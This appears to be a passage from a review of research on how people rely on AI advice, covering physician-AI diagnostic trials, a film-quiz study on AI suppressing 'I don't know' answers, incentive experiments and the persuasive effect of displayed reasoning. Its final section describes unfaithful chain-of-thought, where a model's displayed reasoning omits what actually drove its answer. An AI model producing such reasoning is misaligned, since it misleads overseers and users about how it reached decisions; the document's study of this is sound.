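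The physicians' decisions helped to hide the mistake. When the drug worked, the average physician treated more of the "highly sensitive" patients, so about 19 of those 30 recovered, compared with about 14 of the 30 "less sensitive" ones. A physician who counted recoveries in each group would have thought the labels were correct. To see the mistake, the physician had to compare only treated patients, 70% of whom recovered in each group.

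Even that comparison gave each physician limited evidence, because the average participant treated only about 27 patients with one label and 17 with the other. In samples that small, two groups with identical recovery rates will differ by 14 percentage points or more about a third of the time. A physician with good reason to trust the classification would have been right not to abandon it quickly. Vinas and colleagues did not say whether anyone had validated the AI, but they think participants probably assumed that someone had. They add that most physicians learn to follow established classifications unless they have a strong reason not to.

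The physicians' error in the second experiment is harder to excuse. The average physician treated about 35 patients and left about 25 untreated, and roughly the same share of each group recovered. That is strong evidence against the drug, yet physicians rated it at 68 out of 100 for the "highly sensitive" group. But people also come to believe in useless treatments without any AI, especially when most patients recover anyway. Some physicians may also have misread the question as asking how many treated patients recovered, rather than how much the drug improved recovery. About 70% of treated patients recovered, and the ratings for the "highly sensitive" group were close to 70 in both experiments.

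Vinas and colleagues found the same pattern in an earlier version with lay internet users, where they did not explicitly attribute the classification to an AI. The labels still misled people, which fits the objection of Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu.

### When deferring is rational

Researchers deliberately gave all of these physicians wrong advice. In ordinary use, an AI may be right far more often than the person using it, which would be a strong reason to follow its advice. The philosopher Benjamin Lange (2025) sets out this argument from track record in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. If a source is reliably more accurate than you are, adjusting its verdict to fit your own opinion will tend to make the verdict worse. Preemptionists conclude that the source's verdict should replace your own reasons altogether.

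Lange rejects this conclusion for AI. A system with an excellent record can still lack a fact that its user knows, and its record makes the user more likely to assume that it has considered everything. It also doesn't reveal doubt by hesitating, as a human expert can. And a doctor who discards their own reasons and accepts an unexplained verdict has no basis left for noticing a mistake.

His alternative is a total-evidence account, in which the AI's output is a weighty reason that the user combines with other reasons. In practice, the user defers by default to a system with demonstrated reliability, but withholds or reconsiders deference in four circumstances:

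- The question falls outside the domain in which the system has been validated, as when a physician uses a tool tested on adults for a newborn.
- There is evidence that the system is biased or repeats certain errors.
- A comparably reliable person or system disagrees.
- The user has independent information that the system plausibly did not consider, such as a symptom that the patient mentioned but nobody recorded.

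A physician who finds none of these exceptions will act exactly as a preemptionist would, but has to keep looking for them and therefore keep thinking about the case. Lange also believes that few current systems easily meet the standard of reliability that would justify deference, although some narrow medical imaging tools come close.

A simple calculation shows what is at stake. Take the accuracies from the earlier example of a senior scan reader: the AI is right on 90% of yes/no questions and the physician on 80%, with unrelated errors. Over 100 questions, the expected results are:

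| AI | Physician | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72 |
| Right | Wrong | 18 |
| Wrong | Right | 8 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 |

In that example, the AI is right in 18 of the 26 disagreements, or 69%. A physician who always defers to the AI gets 90 questions right, compared with 80 for one who always overrides it. But at least one of them, physician or AI, is right on 98 questions, so always deferring gives up eight answers that the physician had right.

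Likelihood ratios give the same result and show when to make an exception. If yes and no are equally likely beforehand, and the AI is equally accurate on both, its answer has a likelihood ratio of 9 (90% divided by 10%). The physician's answer has a ratio of 4. When they agree, the ratios multiply to 36, and the shared answer is right about 97% of the time. When they disagree, the odds are 9 to 4 in the AI's favor, so the AI is right about 69% of the time, as before.

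The physician's 80% is only an average. The physician will be nearly certain on some questions and guessing on others. A well-calibrated physician who is 95% sure of an answer has a ratio of 19 for that question, higher than the AI's 9, and should override the AI. At 85% the ratio is under 6, so the physician should defer. The break-even point is 90%, the AI's accuracy.

This rule depends on how well calibrated physicians' confidence is. A physician who feels 95% sure but is right only 80% of the time in such cases will keep overriding an AI that is more likely to be right than they are. Physicians who are overconfident in the AI can make the opposite mistake and accept bad advice.

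By the same arithmetic, a human check becomes harder to justify as AI improves. If the AI were right 98% of the time, it and the physician would disagree on about 21 of every 100 questions, and the physician would be right on fewer than two of them. Overriding the AI would do more harm than good unless the physician could identify those rare cases very precisely.

### Physicians with AI compared with AI alone

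Several randomized trials have compared physicians working alone, physicians with AI and AI alone. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) drew attention to this comparison with its results. Fifty physicians diagnosed written cases, and GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians who could use it.

*Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, lists this trial with two later ones. In 2025, Goh and colleagues tested 92 physicians on patient management decisions. McDuff and colleagues gave 20 physicians 302 difficult published cases and counted how often the correct diagnosis appeared among their ten suggestions. The AI in that study was a version of Google's PaLM 2.

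Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tried to close the gap by changing how clinicians worked with the AI. They had 70 clinicians use a customized GPT-4 that analyzed each case separately, then listed where it agreed and disagreed with the clinician and critiqued each diagnosis. Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, asked 46 dermatology physicians multiple-choice questions before and after showing them answers from CORA, a system that retrieves and cites medical texts.

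| Trial | Physicians alone | Physicians with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% |
| Goh and colleagues (2025), management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% |
| McDuff and colleagues, diagnosis | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% |
| Everett and colleagues, diagnosis | 75% | 82% or 85% | 87% |
| Chanda and colleagues, dermatology | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% |

The last figure for AI alone is calculated from the counts that Chanda and colleagues report. In every trial, physicians scored higher with AI than without it, and AI alone scored highest. Some of the gaps between AI alone and physicians with AI are small. Everett and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between their AI and the clinicians who used it, and the two scores in the management trial are nearly identical. A meta-analysis by Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), *Human–large language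 model collaboration in clinical medicine*, found that physicians with AI did not always outperform AI alone.

These models are also well behind the current ones. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* includes a newer comparison by Brodeur and colleagues, in which OpenAI's o1 scored 89% on management reasoning and physicians scored 34%. The study did not test physicians working with o1, so it does not show whether they would have narrowed the gap or lowered the model's score.

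Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025), in *First, do NOHARM*, used questions that primary care physicians had actually sent to specialists, without filling in missing context or removing distractions. They randomly varied whether 101 American generalists could use AI on each case. The physicians did better with AI, but still scored below many AI systems alone and often left out valuable recommendations that the AI had given them. Had they included those recommendations, their answers would have scored higher than both the AI's answers and the ones they actually gave. The physicians therefore contributed something that the AI had missed, as the total-evidence account predicts.

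### What physicians do with disagreements

Chanda and colleagues recorded 736 decisions in enough detail to compare them with the 90% and 80% example.

| CORA | Physician at first | Decisions | Final answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 473 | 467 |
| Right | Wrong | 171 | 110 |
| Wrong | Right | 48 | 31 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 44 | 0 |

In 219 decisions, either the physician's initial answer or CORA's was right, but not both. CORA was right in 171 of these (78%). The physicians' final answers were right in 141, so they would have been right in 30 more if they had always adopted CORA's answer. They resisted 65% of the wrong advice when their own answer had been right, but rejected 36% of the right advice when their own answer had been wrong, and there was far more right advice than wrong.

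The physicians used some judgment about when to defer to the system. Chanda and colleagues point out that physicians kept 31 of the 48 correct answers, whereas indiscriminate deference would have left almost none. But their judgment was not good enough to outperform a policy of always deferring.

CORA and the physicians were both wrong in 44 decisions, compared with about 27 expected if their errors had been independent. Presumably some questions were difficult for everyone. Even so, at least one of them was right in 94% of decisions, well above the 87.5% that always deferring to CORA would have achieved.

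Physicians seem to have relied on CORA's citations when deciding whether to trust its answer over their own. When they were wrong and CORA was right, they switched 77% of the time if they judged that at least one citation supported its answer, and 34% of the time if they judged that none did. When they were right and CORA was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases where they saw no supporting citation, but in only eight of 23 where they saw one. Citations were a useful signal overall, since CORA was right more often when its sources supported its answer, but they were misleading when a wrong answer looked well sourced. These comparisons are not randomized, so physicians who already found CORA's answer convincing may have judged its citations more generously.

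Other trials found a similar reluctance to accept corrections. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), individual physicians corrected between 35% and 47% of their initial errors after seeing the AI's advice, although that advice was not always right. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the model was right on 97.7% of cases, yet 8.3% of the pathologists' diagnoses were still wrong after they had seen its predictions. They changed a right diagnosis to a wrong one in only 0.6% of cases. With an AI this accurate, underreliance led to many more errors than overreliance did.

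Physicians may defer more where they know less. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) reports that nine primary care physicians left their plans unchanged in 22.1% of familiar clinic cases after reading an AI's recommendations, but in only 7.5% of specialist cases. On the specialist cases, their adherence to guidelines rose from 30.2% to 60.4%. We would expect this pattern if physicians deferred rationally, though a study of nine participants is weak evidence.

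The order in which the clinician and the AI give their opinions also matters, and it affects the AI as well as the clinician. When clinicians in the trial by Everett and colleagues gave their opinion first, all three of their diagnoses reappeared in the AI's analysis, which was meant to be independent, in 48% of sampled cases. When the AI went first, all three diagnoses matched in only 3%. A physician who types in a diagnosis and then asks for a second opinion may therefore just get the same diagnosis back, and should not treat the agreement as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 36.

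Showing the AI's opinion first avoids this problem but exposes the physician to anchoring. In this trial, clinicians who saw the AI's opinion first scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps than those who saw it second. Anchoring on an adviser's opinion usually helps when the adviser is more accurate, but it would do harm on a case that the AI gets wrong. Among clinicians who gave their own opinion first, AI advice lowered the score on the final diagnosis and next steps in 8% of cases. In the two groups, 96% and 97% of participants agreed that the AI's recommendations had increased their confidence in their diagnoses.

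### From test cases to patients

Some physicians and investors now argue that AI should make decisions without human involvement. In August 2026, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel and three co-authors published *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* in the medical journal JAMA. They argue that AI alone is likely to provide better care than physicians, whether or not those physicians use AI, in tasks such as taking a history, diagnosing and choosing treatment.

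Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarizes the evidence for deferring to AI. It cites a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine, which found that combining people with AI improved results where people alone had outperformed the AI, but worsened them where the AI alone had done better. The essay attributes the worse results partly to algorithm aversion, which it says is strongest among highly trained experts. It also warns that physicians who rely on AI may lose the skills they need to check it.

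The paper acknowledges that most of its evidence comes from simulated cases. Medical Economics notes that two of its authors also have a financial interest in the outcome. Neal Khosla runs the AI healthcare company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla has invested in both Curai and OpenAI. These interests are a reason to check the paper's selection of studies, but the trials by independent academic groups point in the same direction.

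The American Medical Association disagrees. Its chief executive, John Whyte, told Axios that "physicians have to be in the loop" and asked whether anyone with chest pain would want a language model to treat them (*Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, 2026). But even if patients prefer a human doctor, it does not follow that the doctor should overrule the AI's diagnosis.

The physician Sumant Ranji gives a more substantial reply in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*. He argues that most of these studies measure processes, such as whether a doctor orders the recommended test, and that hospitals have learned over decades that better processes do not always lead to better health. A written case also gives the AI facts that a physician would have to obtain from a patient. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* cites earlier work in which clinicians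 outperformed a conversational AI on the practicality and cost-effectiveness of care plans in actual clinics.

The performance of AI alone also varies by model. Wu and colleagues found that following a model's recommendations could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of the specialist consultation cases, depending on the model. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, which a physician can catch only by thinking of something the AI did not mention.

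Evidence from routine care is less common. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. Radiologists rejected 30% of the clots the AI flagged at first, and 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or begun to check it less.

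When radiologists diagnosed a clot that the AI had not found, 54% of the follow-up scans within 30 days showed no clot according to both a radiologist and the AI. This suggests that many of the overrides were mistaken, although some clots could have cleared in the meantime and not every patient had another scan. Mortality did not change after the hospitals introduced the AI.

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* reports a trial that measured patients' health. Researchers in Kenya randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who provide much of the primary care in the 16 participating facilities, to work with or without a language model, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other. The adjusted odds ratio was 0.77 (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), so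 the results are compatible with a substantial benefit or a slight harm. The reviewers found no sign that the AI had made care less safe. Every patient saw a clinician, so the trial cannot show whether patients would have done better or worse if the clinician had always deferred to the AI.

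## A quiz experiment: why people stop saying "I don't know"

Most of the physician trials scored the answers participants gave, so they could not show whether AI advice makes people less willing to admit that they don't know. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro measured this directly in five online experiments with 3,132 people (*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, 2026).

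### Six questions about films

Every participant received the same six questions about visual details in films, such as the color of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle that Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They could decline any question by writing "I don't know" or leaving the space blank. A hesitant guess such as "green?" counted as an answer.

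The researchers chose details that people rarely write about online, because a language model trained mostly on text is likely to invent them. They used StepFun's Step 3.5 Flash, which got these questions wrong almost every time. If an AI is usually right, people who stop saying "I don't know" may be delegating sensibly. Here the advice was usually wrong, so Marcoccia and colleagues argue that sensible delegation cannot explain any drop in "I don't know" answers.

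That argument is only partly convincing. Following the advice didn't help participants, but they couldn't have known that in advance. They never saw the model's name, and they may have expected it to be as accurate as the assistants they normally use. The experiments therefore show how people respond to an AI of unknown reliability, but don't prove that trusting it was unreasonable.

In Study 1a, 314 people answered the questions either alone or with a button that sent the question to the AI. Those without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, compared with 6% for those with the button. The live AI had failed to respond to about a tenth of requests, so in Study 1b, with 310 new participants, the researchers replaced it with three recorded replies per question and showed one at random. Participants declined to answer 44% of the questions without AI and 3% with it.

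Participants in these studies chose whether to ask, but search engines now often display an AI summary that nobody requested. In Study 4, the AI's reply appeared beside each question without participants asking for it, and the rate at which they declined to answer fell from 35% to 1%.

### More answers, fewer of them right

Study 2 also asked its 812 participants how confident they were in each answer, from 0 to 100. Among those who were not paid for accuracy, average confidence was 29.6 without AI and 75.9 with it. This is what happened to every 100 questions in those two groups:

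| | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 28 | 10 |
| Wrong | 55 | 89 |
| Declined | 17 | 1 |

People without AI were well calibrated on average, with confidence of about 30 and 28% of questions answered correctly. People with AI were overconfident by about 66 points. Fewer people with AI declined to answer, which could explain part of the 46-point rise in confidence, since someone who declines presumably reports low confidence. But even if every declined question had a confidence rating of zero, this would explain only about six points of the rise.

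With the AI, wrong answers rose by 34 per 100 questions, while declined questions fell by 16 and right answers fell by 18. People therefore made wrong guesses where they would otherwise have said "I don't know", and they must also have given up answers that they knew or could have worked out.

The unpaid groups with AI scored between 7% and 11% in Studies 2 to 4, close to what they would have scored by copying the AI's replies. Two of the 18 recorded replies, a green turtle and a white uniform with blue trim, roughly match entries on the researchers' list of acceptable answers. Someone who copied every reply would have scored about 11% if the researchers accepted both.

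Press coverage has made the results look slightly more dramatic than they were. *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* (Constantin, 2026) pairs a fall in the rate of declining to answer, from 44% to 3%, with a rise in confidence from 30% to 76%, but these figures come from different studies. In the study that measured confidence, the rate of declining fell from 17% to 1%. Marcoccia and colleagues suspect that asking people to rate their confidence encouraged them to guess, even without AI.

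### The threshold for answering

Psychologists studied the decision to withhold an answer long before chatbots existed. *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy* (Koriat and Goldsmith, 1996) showed that people who are allowed to withhold answers report less from memory, but more accurately. Koriat and Goldsmith proposed that a person thinks of a candidate answer, judges how likely it is to be right, and gives it only if that likelihood is above a threshold. The threshold rises when the penalty for errors is larger.

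The payment rule in Studies 2 to 4 implies an exact threshold. Paid participants gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. If *p* is the chance of being right, answering earns on average:

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 20*p* − 10 cents

This is positive only when *p* is above 50%, so a participant who wants to maximize earnings should answer only when more than 50% sure.

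Marcoccia and colleagues suggest that a fluent AI answer lowers the threshold at which people feel they know enough to respond, rather than reducing what they know. They assigned people to the groups at random, so those with AI should have remembered the films about as well as those without. Payment also made the AI groups answer more questions correctly, although the advice was the same, so these participants could evidently do better than they did when nothing was at stake.

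The confidence ratings fit at least as well with another explanation, that people believed the AI's answer and became confident enough to meet their usual threshold for answering. Suppose someone is 30% sure that the uniform was red, normally answers only when at least 50% sure, and sees the AI answer "blue". If the AI merely lowered that threshold to 20%, this person would answer "red" and still be only 30% sure. More doubtful answers like this would reduce average confidence, but confidence more than doubled.

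Paid participants behaved consistently with this. With AI, their average confidence was 73.5. If that confidence had been accurate, answering would have earned them about five cents per question. Instead, they lost about six cents per question because only 17% of their answers were right. Their mistake was overconfidence, since answering made sense given how sure they felt.

Marcoccia and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot tell whether people trusted the AI, felt that answering had become less risky, or stopped noticing their own doubt because the reply was fluent. The best remedy depends on the cause. Penalties for errors make people require more confidence before they answer, but someone who is mistakenly 76% sure needs information about how often the AI is wrong.

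### What payment for accuracy changed

Study 2 explained the payment rule once, at the start. Study 3, with 843 people, repeated it beside every question and dropped the confidence ratings. Study 4 had 853 participants and kept the reminders.

| | No AI, unpaid | No AI, paid | AI, unpaid | AI, paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 2: declined | 17% | 21% | 1% | 2% |
| Study 2: right | 28% | 33% | 10% | 17% |
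| Study 3: declined | 32% | 41% | 2% | 8% |
| Study 3: right | 28% | 27% | 11% | 16% |
| Study 4: declined | 35% | 39% | 1% | 7% |
| Study 4: right | 27% | 27% | 7% | 14% |

Payment made people with AI more accurate in all three studies. When they could choose whether to consult the AI, payment also reduced how often they did so, from 5.4 to 4.9 of the six questions in Study 2 and from 5.3 to 4.5 in Study 3. But even with payment, people with AI still declined to answer far less often than people without it, and they got fewer questions right.

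The researchers preregistered a prediction that payment would make people decline to answer more often, but less so when AI was available. The data did not support the second part. In Study 3, payment raised declining by nine percentage points without AI and by six with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance, and Studies 2 and 4 found no significant difference either. In relative terms, payment had a larger effect with AI, more than quadrupling the rate of declining, compared with an increase of just over a quarter without AI. People with AI still responded to payment, although they hardly ever declined without it.

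Paying for right answers can even leave people with a good reason to follow an AI that is less accurate than they are. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show this with a simple model in which working out an answer takes effort and accepting the AI's answer takes none. A person who wants the best return on that effort accepts the AI's answer when:

AI's chance of being right ≥ own chance of being right − effort cost / (reward + penalty)

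Suppose the reward and penalty are 10 cents each, as in the film quiz, and thinking through a question feels as bad as losing two cents. The last term is then 2 / 20, or 10 percentage points. Someone who would be right 80% of the time by thinking does as well, once effort is counted, by accepting the answer of an AI that is right 70% of the time. If the reward and penalty were $10 each, avoiding the same effort would justify giving up only a tenth of a percentage point of accuracy.

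Holstein and colleagues then tested bonuses for independent work. They gave 180 people five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted photographs, with an AI's suggestion beside each. Participants who were paid only for right answers accepted the suggestion without attempting the task 51% of the time. That rate fell to 13% when they could earn a bonus for any right answer of their own, and to 20% when the bonus applied only where the AI had low confidence.

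These large drops in reliance hardly changed accuracy, which was 64.3% without a bonus, 63.2% with the general bonus and 65.3% with the targeted one. Some participants claimed to be solving the task themselves and then entered the AI's answer to collect the bonus. Even the targeted bonus made people reject more suggestions on photographs where the AI was better than they were. An employer who measures only how often staff override an AI could therefore mistake either behavior for better judgement.

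In another experiment, reported in *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), a bonus raised the accuracy of unaided raters from 61.4% to 67.1% on items that the AI got wrong. The bonus did not reduce overreliance among raters who had the AI's help.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, studied a similar problem with an AI that was right about half the time. They use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny. Across three experiments and a small online replication, 1,372 participants solved seven puzzles from an adapted Cognitive Reflection Test, where the intuitive answer to each puzzle is wrong. In the best-known example, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs five.

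Some participants could consult a chatbot based on GPT-4o. Hidden instructions made it give the right answer to some puzzles and the intuitive but wrong answer to others, each with a short explanation. In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 could use the chatbot.

| | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|
| No AI | 45.8% |
| AI set to give the right answer | 71.0% |
| AI set to give a wrong answer | 31.5% |

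People consulted the chatbot on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they followed 93% of its right answers and 80% of its wrong ones. The 80% overstates the AI's influence, because the chatbot gave the same wrong answer that many people reach on their own. The drop from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm, although it also includes puzzles on which people never opened the chat.

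People with this very unreliable AI averaged about 51% (the mean of 71.0% and 31.5%), still slightly better than people without it. Their confidence rose more than their accuracy, from 65% to 77%, and was not significantly lower among those who had received more wrong answers. Shaw and Nave accept that surrender can be reasonable when the AI is better than its user.

The experiments did not measure how people thought, though. If a participant consulted the chatbot and gave its wrong answer, the researchers counted this as surrender, even if the participant had studied the explanation and found it convincing. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that people adopt a chatbot's wrong answers, but weaker evidence that they have stopped thinking.

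In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Among those who used the chatbot at least twice, people under time pressure solved 71% of the puzzles when the chatbot was set to answer correctly and 12% when it was set to answer incorrectly. Without the time limit, the figures were 80% and 20%.

In the third experiment, with 450 people, one group both earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each right answer and learned immediately whether each answer was right. They rejected 42% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20% in the other group, though they still followed most of them. They also followed its right answers slightly more often, 92% of the time instead of 88%, so they were better at telling good advice from bad and not just more suspicious.

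This group received both money and feedback, so the experiment cannot show which helped. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) tested feedback separately in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* Participants discussed five science and logic questions with an AI that the researchers instructed to argue for a particular answer. With feedback after each conversation, people adopted the answers of an always-right AI 67% of the time and those of an always-wrong AI 21% of the time. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, so people had not learned which AI to trust.

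Feedback did not fully protect people either. In the first experiment, with 123 students, those who had seen the AI get four answers wrong still adopted its answer to a fifth question 61% of the time. The researchers picked a question on which each student was unsure, and estimated that about 40% would have switched by chance. Feedback may still be what the film quiz lacked. Its paid participants knew errors would cost them money, but Marcoccia and colleagues do not describe telling them during the quiz which answers were wrong.

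### From quiz players to professionals

The film quiz percentages should not be applied to doctors or analysts. Participants were lay people recruited online for a base payment of 30 pence, the questions were trivial, and a mistake cost 10 cents at most. A professional usually knows more about the subject and has a reputation to protect. Jones and colleagues found that people who were more confident in their first answer were harder to persuade, which suggests specialists would resist wrong advice better within their own field than outside it.

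The AI in the experiment was also unusually inaccurate. In July 2026, Marcoccia and colleagues put the six questions to GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which answered most of them correctly. When asked which animal is on the bow of the pirate ship in *Asterix and Obelix*, Claude replied that it changes from album to album, instead of naming one. People who said "I don't know" less often when using models like these would mostly get more answers right. But all three models gave wrong answers about Monica's car, and a user who had just received several good answers would have had little reason to doubt that one. Nobody has yet tested whether people stop saying "I don't know" to the same extent when the AI is usually right.

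Professionals have their own ways of saying "I don't know". A radiologist can ask for another scan, a pathologist can report that a sample is inadequate, and an analyst can write that the evidence is inconclusive. AI advice could make these responses less common, but in the aneurysm study by Kim and colleagues, false alarms from the AI led residents to recommend more follow-up scans. The residents could examine the scans themselves, whereas the quiz players had only their memory of a film.

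To find out which effect is more common, researchers would have to give professionals cases with too little information for a firm conclusion and count how often they say so with and without AI. A trial that records only right and wrong answers would not measure this.

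## Displayed reasoning: when explanations persuade without informing

Many AI systems now display reasoning along with their answers. Experiments show that some kinds of explanation help people notice when an answer is wrong, while others mostly make people more willing to agree.

### What users see of a chain of thought

A chain of thought is the step-by-step text a model produces before or alongside its answer. Language models write one piece of text at a time, each based on everything before it, so intermediate steps give the model more computation and partial results to build on. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* that the practical purpose of these steps is to make the final answer more accurate and easier to steer and moderate. A chain of thought often reads like a person thinking aloud, with plans, doubts and corrections.

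A model's displayed reasoning may not show how it reached its answer. For example, a model might favor an option because of how the user worded the question, then write out reasoning that never mentions the wording. Researchers call such reasoning unfaithful. It can still lead to a correct answer, because the steps can help the model without describing its computation.

Users often don't see the model's chain of thought. Depending on the product, they may see a summary by a smaller model, or only a status label such as "analysing". Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, write that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all appear to show summaries. A summary may leave out parts of the chain, including expressions of doubt, and the chain may itself misdescribe the model's computation.

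### A hiring decision with one fact the AI lacked

*Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested what happens when people read an AI's reasoning but know something important that the AI does not. In the study, 752 online participants acted as hiring managers. Each candidate had ratings from 1 to 5 for education, experience and personality fit, and a formula that gave personality fit the most weight determined who should be hired. Participants learned from ten past hiring decisions and earned 7.5 cents for each correct decision.

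For the first 20 candidates, participants and the AI saw only education and experience. For the next 20, participants also saw personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI did not have this rating. Participants always decided alone first, a common precaution against deference, then decided again after seeing the AI's recommendation. One group saw only the recommendation, another also saw one paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw three paragraphs.

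| | No reasoning | One paragraph | Three paragraphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI, without the fit rating | 88.7% | 90.0% | 90.7% |
| Agreed with the AI, with the fit rating | 77.3% | 81.3% | 81.7% |
| Rise in accuracy with the fit rating | 18.2 points | 16.2 points | 15.0 points |

When participants knew the fit rating, seeing the AI's reasoning raised their agreement with the AI by about four percentage points. Knowing the rating still made them more accurate, but the gain was 11% smaller with one paragraph of reasoning and 18% smaller with three, so "crowds out" in the paper's title refers to a partial loss.

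Even that may overstate the loss. Chen and colleagues report that reasoning modestly improved accuracy in the first phase, when the AI had all the information participants had. Higher accuracy in the first phase makes the rise in the second phase smaller, even if people use the fit rating equally well.

### How a person comes to drop decisive information

In one example from the paper, the AI recommended rejecting a candidate rated 1 for education and 3 for experience. The displayed reason was that the employer had turned down an earlier candidate with the same experience and much better education, rated 4.

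Suppose the participant also knows that the new candidate's personality fit is 5 and the earlier candidate's was 1. The formula multiplies education by 1, experience by 1.2 and personality fit by 1.5:

new candidate: (1 × 1) + (3 × 1.2) + (5 × 1.5) = 12.1

earlier candidate: (4 × 1) + (3 × 1.2) + (1 × 1.5) = 9.1

The new candidate is stronger, and the earlier rejection is no reason to reject them. Participants did not know the formula, but they could learn from the past decisions that personality fit mattered.

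The participant decides to hire, and the AI then recommends rejection. If only the recommendation appears, an obvious explanation for the disagreement is that the AI doesn't have the personality fit rating. The displayed reasoning instead draws attention to the earlier candidate, who was better educated, equally experienced and rejected. These statements are all true, so checking them uncovers no mistake. The participant will notice the problem only by asking whether the argument still holds once personality fit is included.

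The reasoning also adds no evidence, because the participant has already seen both candidates' ratings and the earlier decision. Its likelihood ratio is therefore 1, but a participant who treats it as a new reason to reject will still move towards the AI's position.

This account fits the results, but the experiment recorded only participants' decisions, not their reasoning. Three paragraphs produced almost the same agreement as one, so participants do not seem to have counted each reason as separate evidence. Seeing any plausible argument may have been enough to persuade them.

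The reasoning in this experiment was also tidier than a real chain of thought. The reasoning from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro was too long to read in the time available, so the researchers had a model rewrite it. They asked for three reasons supporting the decision in the long version. In the short version, they wanted a clear decision and ruled out conclusions such as "difficult to decide". The experiment is therefore good evidence about short, one-sided summaries, but it does not show how people respond to a chain of thought that includes the model's doubts.

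The participants may not be typical of professionals either. More than half had some hiring experience, but they judged invented candidates and never learned which of their decisions were right. Chen and colleagues think experts could be less susceptible because they trust their own knowledge, or more susceptible if the AI uses the authoritative language of their field.

### Raw chains, summaries and arguments on both sides

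Palod and colleagues showed people a raw chain of thought. They gave high-school graduates difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Participants knew enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. Each person judged whether eight answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 were correct, and earned 25 cents for each correct judgement. Half of the answers were wrong. There were five groups of 25 people.

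| What people saw with the answer | Accepted right answers | Accepted wrong answers | Judgements that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 53.8% |
| Raw chain of thought | 75.0% | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Summary of the chain | 66.0% | 51.0% | 56.2% |
| Argument for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 60.4% |

The researchers conclude that chains of thought and one-sided arguments persuade people without informing them, but their figures show a milder effect. The raw chain of thought raised acceptance of right answers by about 15 points without changing acceptance of wrong ones, which is an improvement. Only the one-sided argument increased acceptance of wrong answers, by less than four points. Giving both sides reduced it by seven points, but each group made only about 100 judgements of wrong answers, so a difference of that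 size could easily be due to chance.

People were poor judges of which explanations helped them. They said that 83% of the one-sided arguments helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, compared with 56.5% of the raw chains. But a different model wrote the one-sided arguments after DeepSeek R1 had answered, so those arguments could not describe how R1 reached its answers. When people found a raw chain helpful, they accepted the answer 87% of the time, and 44% of the answers they accepted were wrong.

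Other studies suggest that many readers judge reasoning by whether it seems sensible or reaches a conclusion they like. In *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), people's trust in a model depended mainly on whether they agreed with its answer, even when its reasoning contained errors. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), six of the people who reviewed an AI agent's work said they had accepted a wrong result because the process leading to it looked reasonable.

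Participants in *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) found long reasoning chains repetitive and badly organized, and had trouble following them when the model corrected itself or changed direction. A summary solves these problems, but cutting the false starts may remove signs that the model had difficulty with the task.

### Longer explanations, more confidence

Steyvers and colleagues tested the effect of length using explanations written to justify an answer, rather than chains of thought. They showed 179 people answers in three lengths. The shortest had a median of nine words and gave only the answer and the model's confidence in it. Depending on the model, the median length was 24 to 34 words for short explanations and 64 to 115 for long ones. Readers then estimated the chance that each answer was right.

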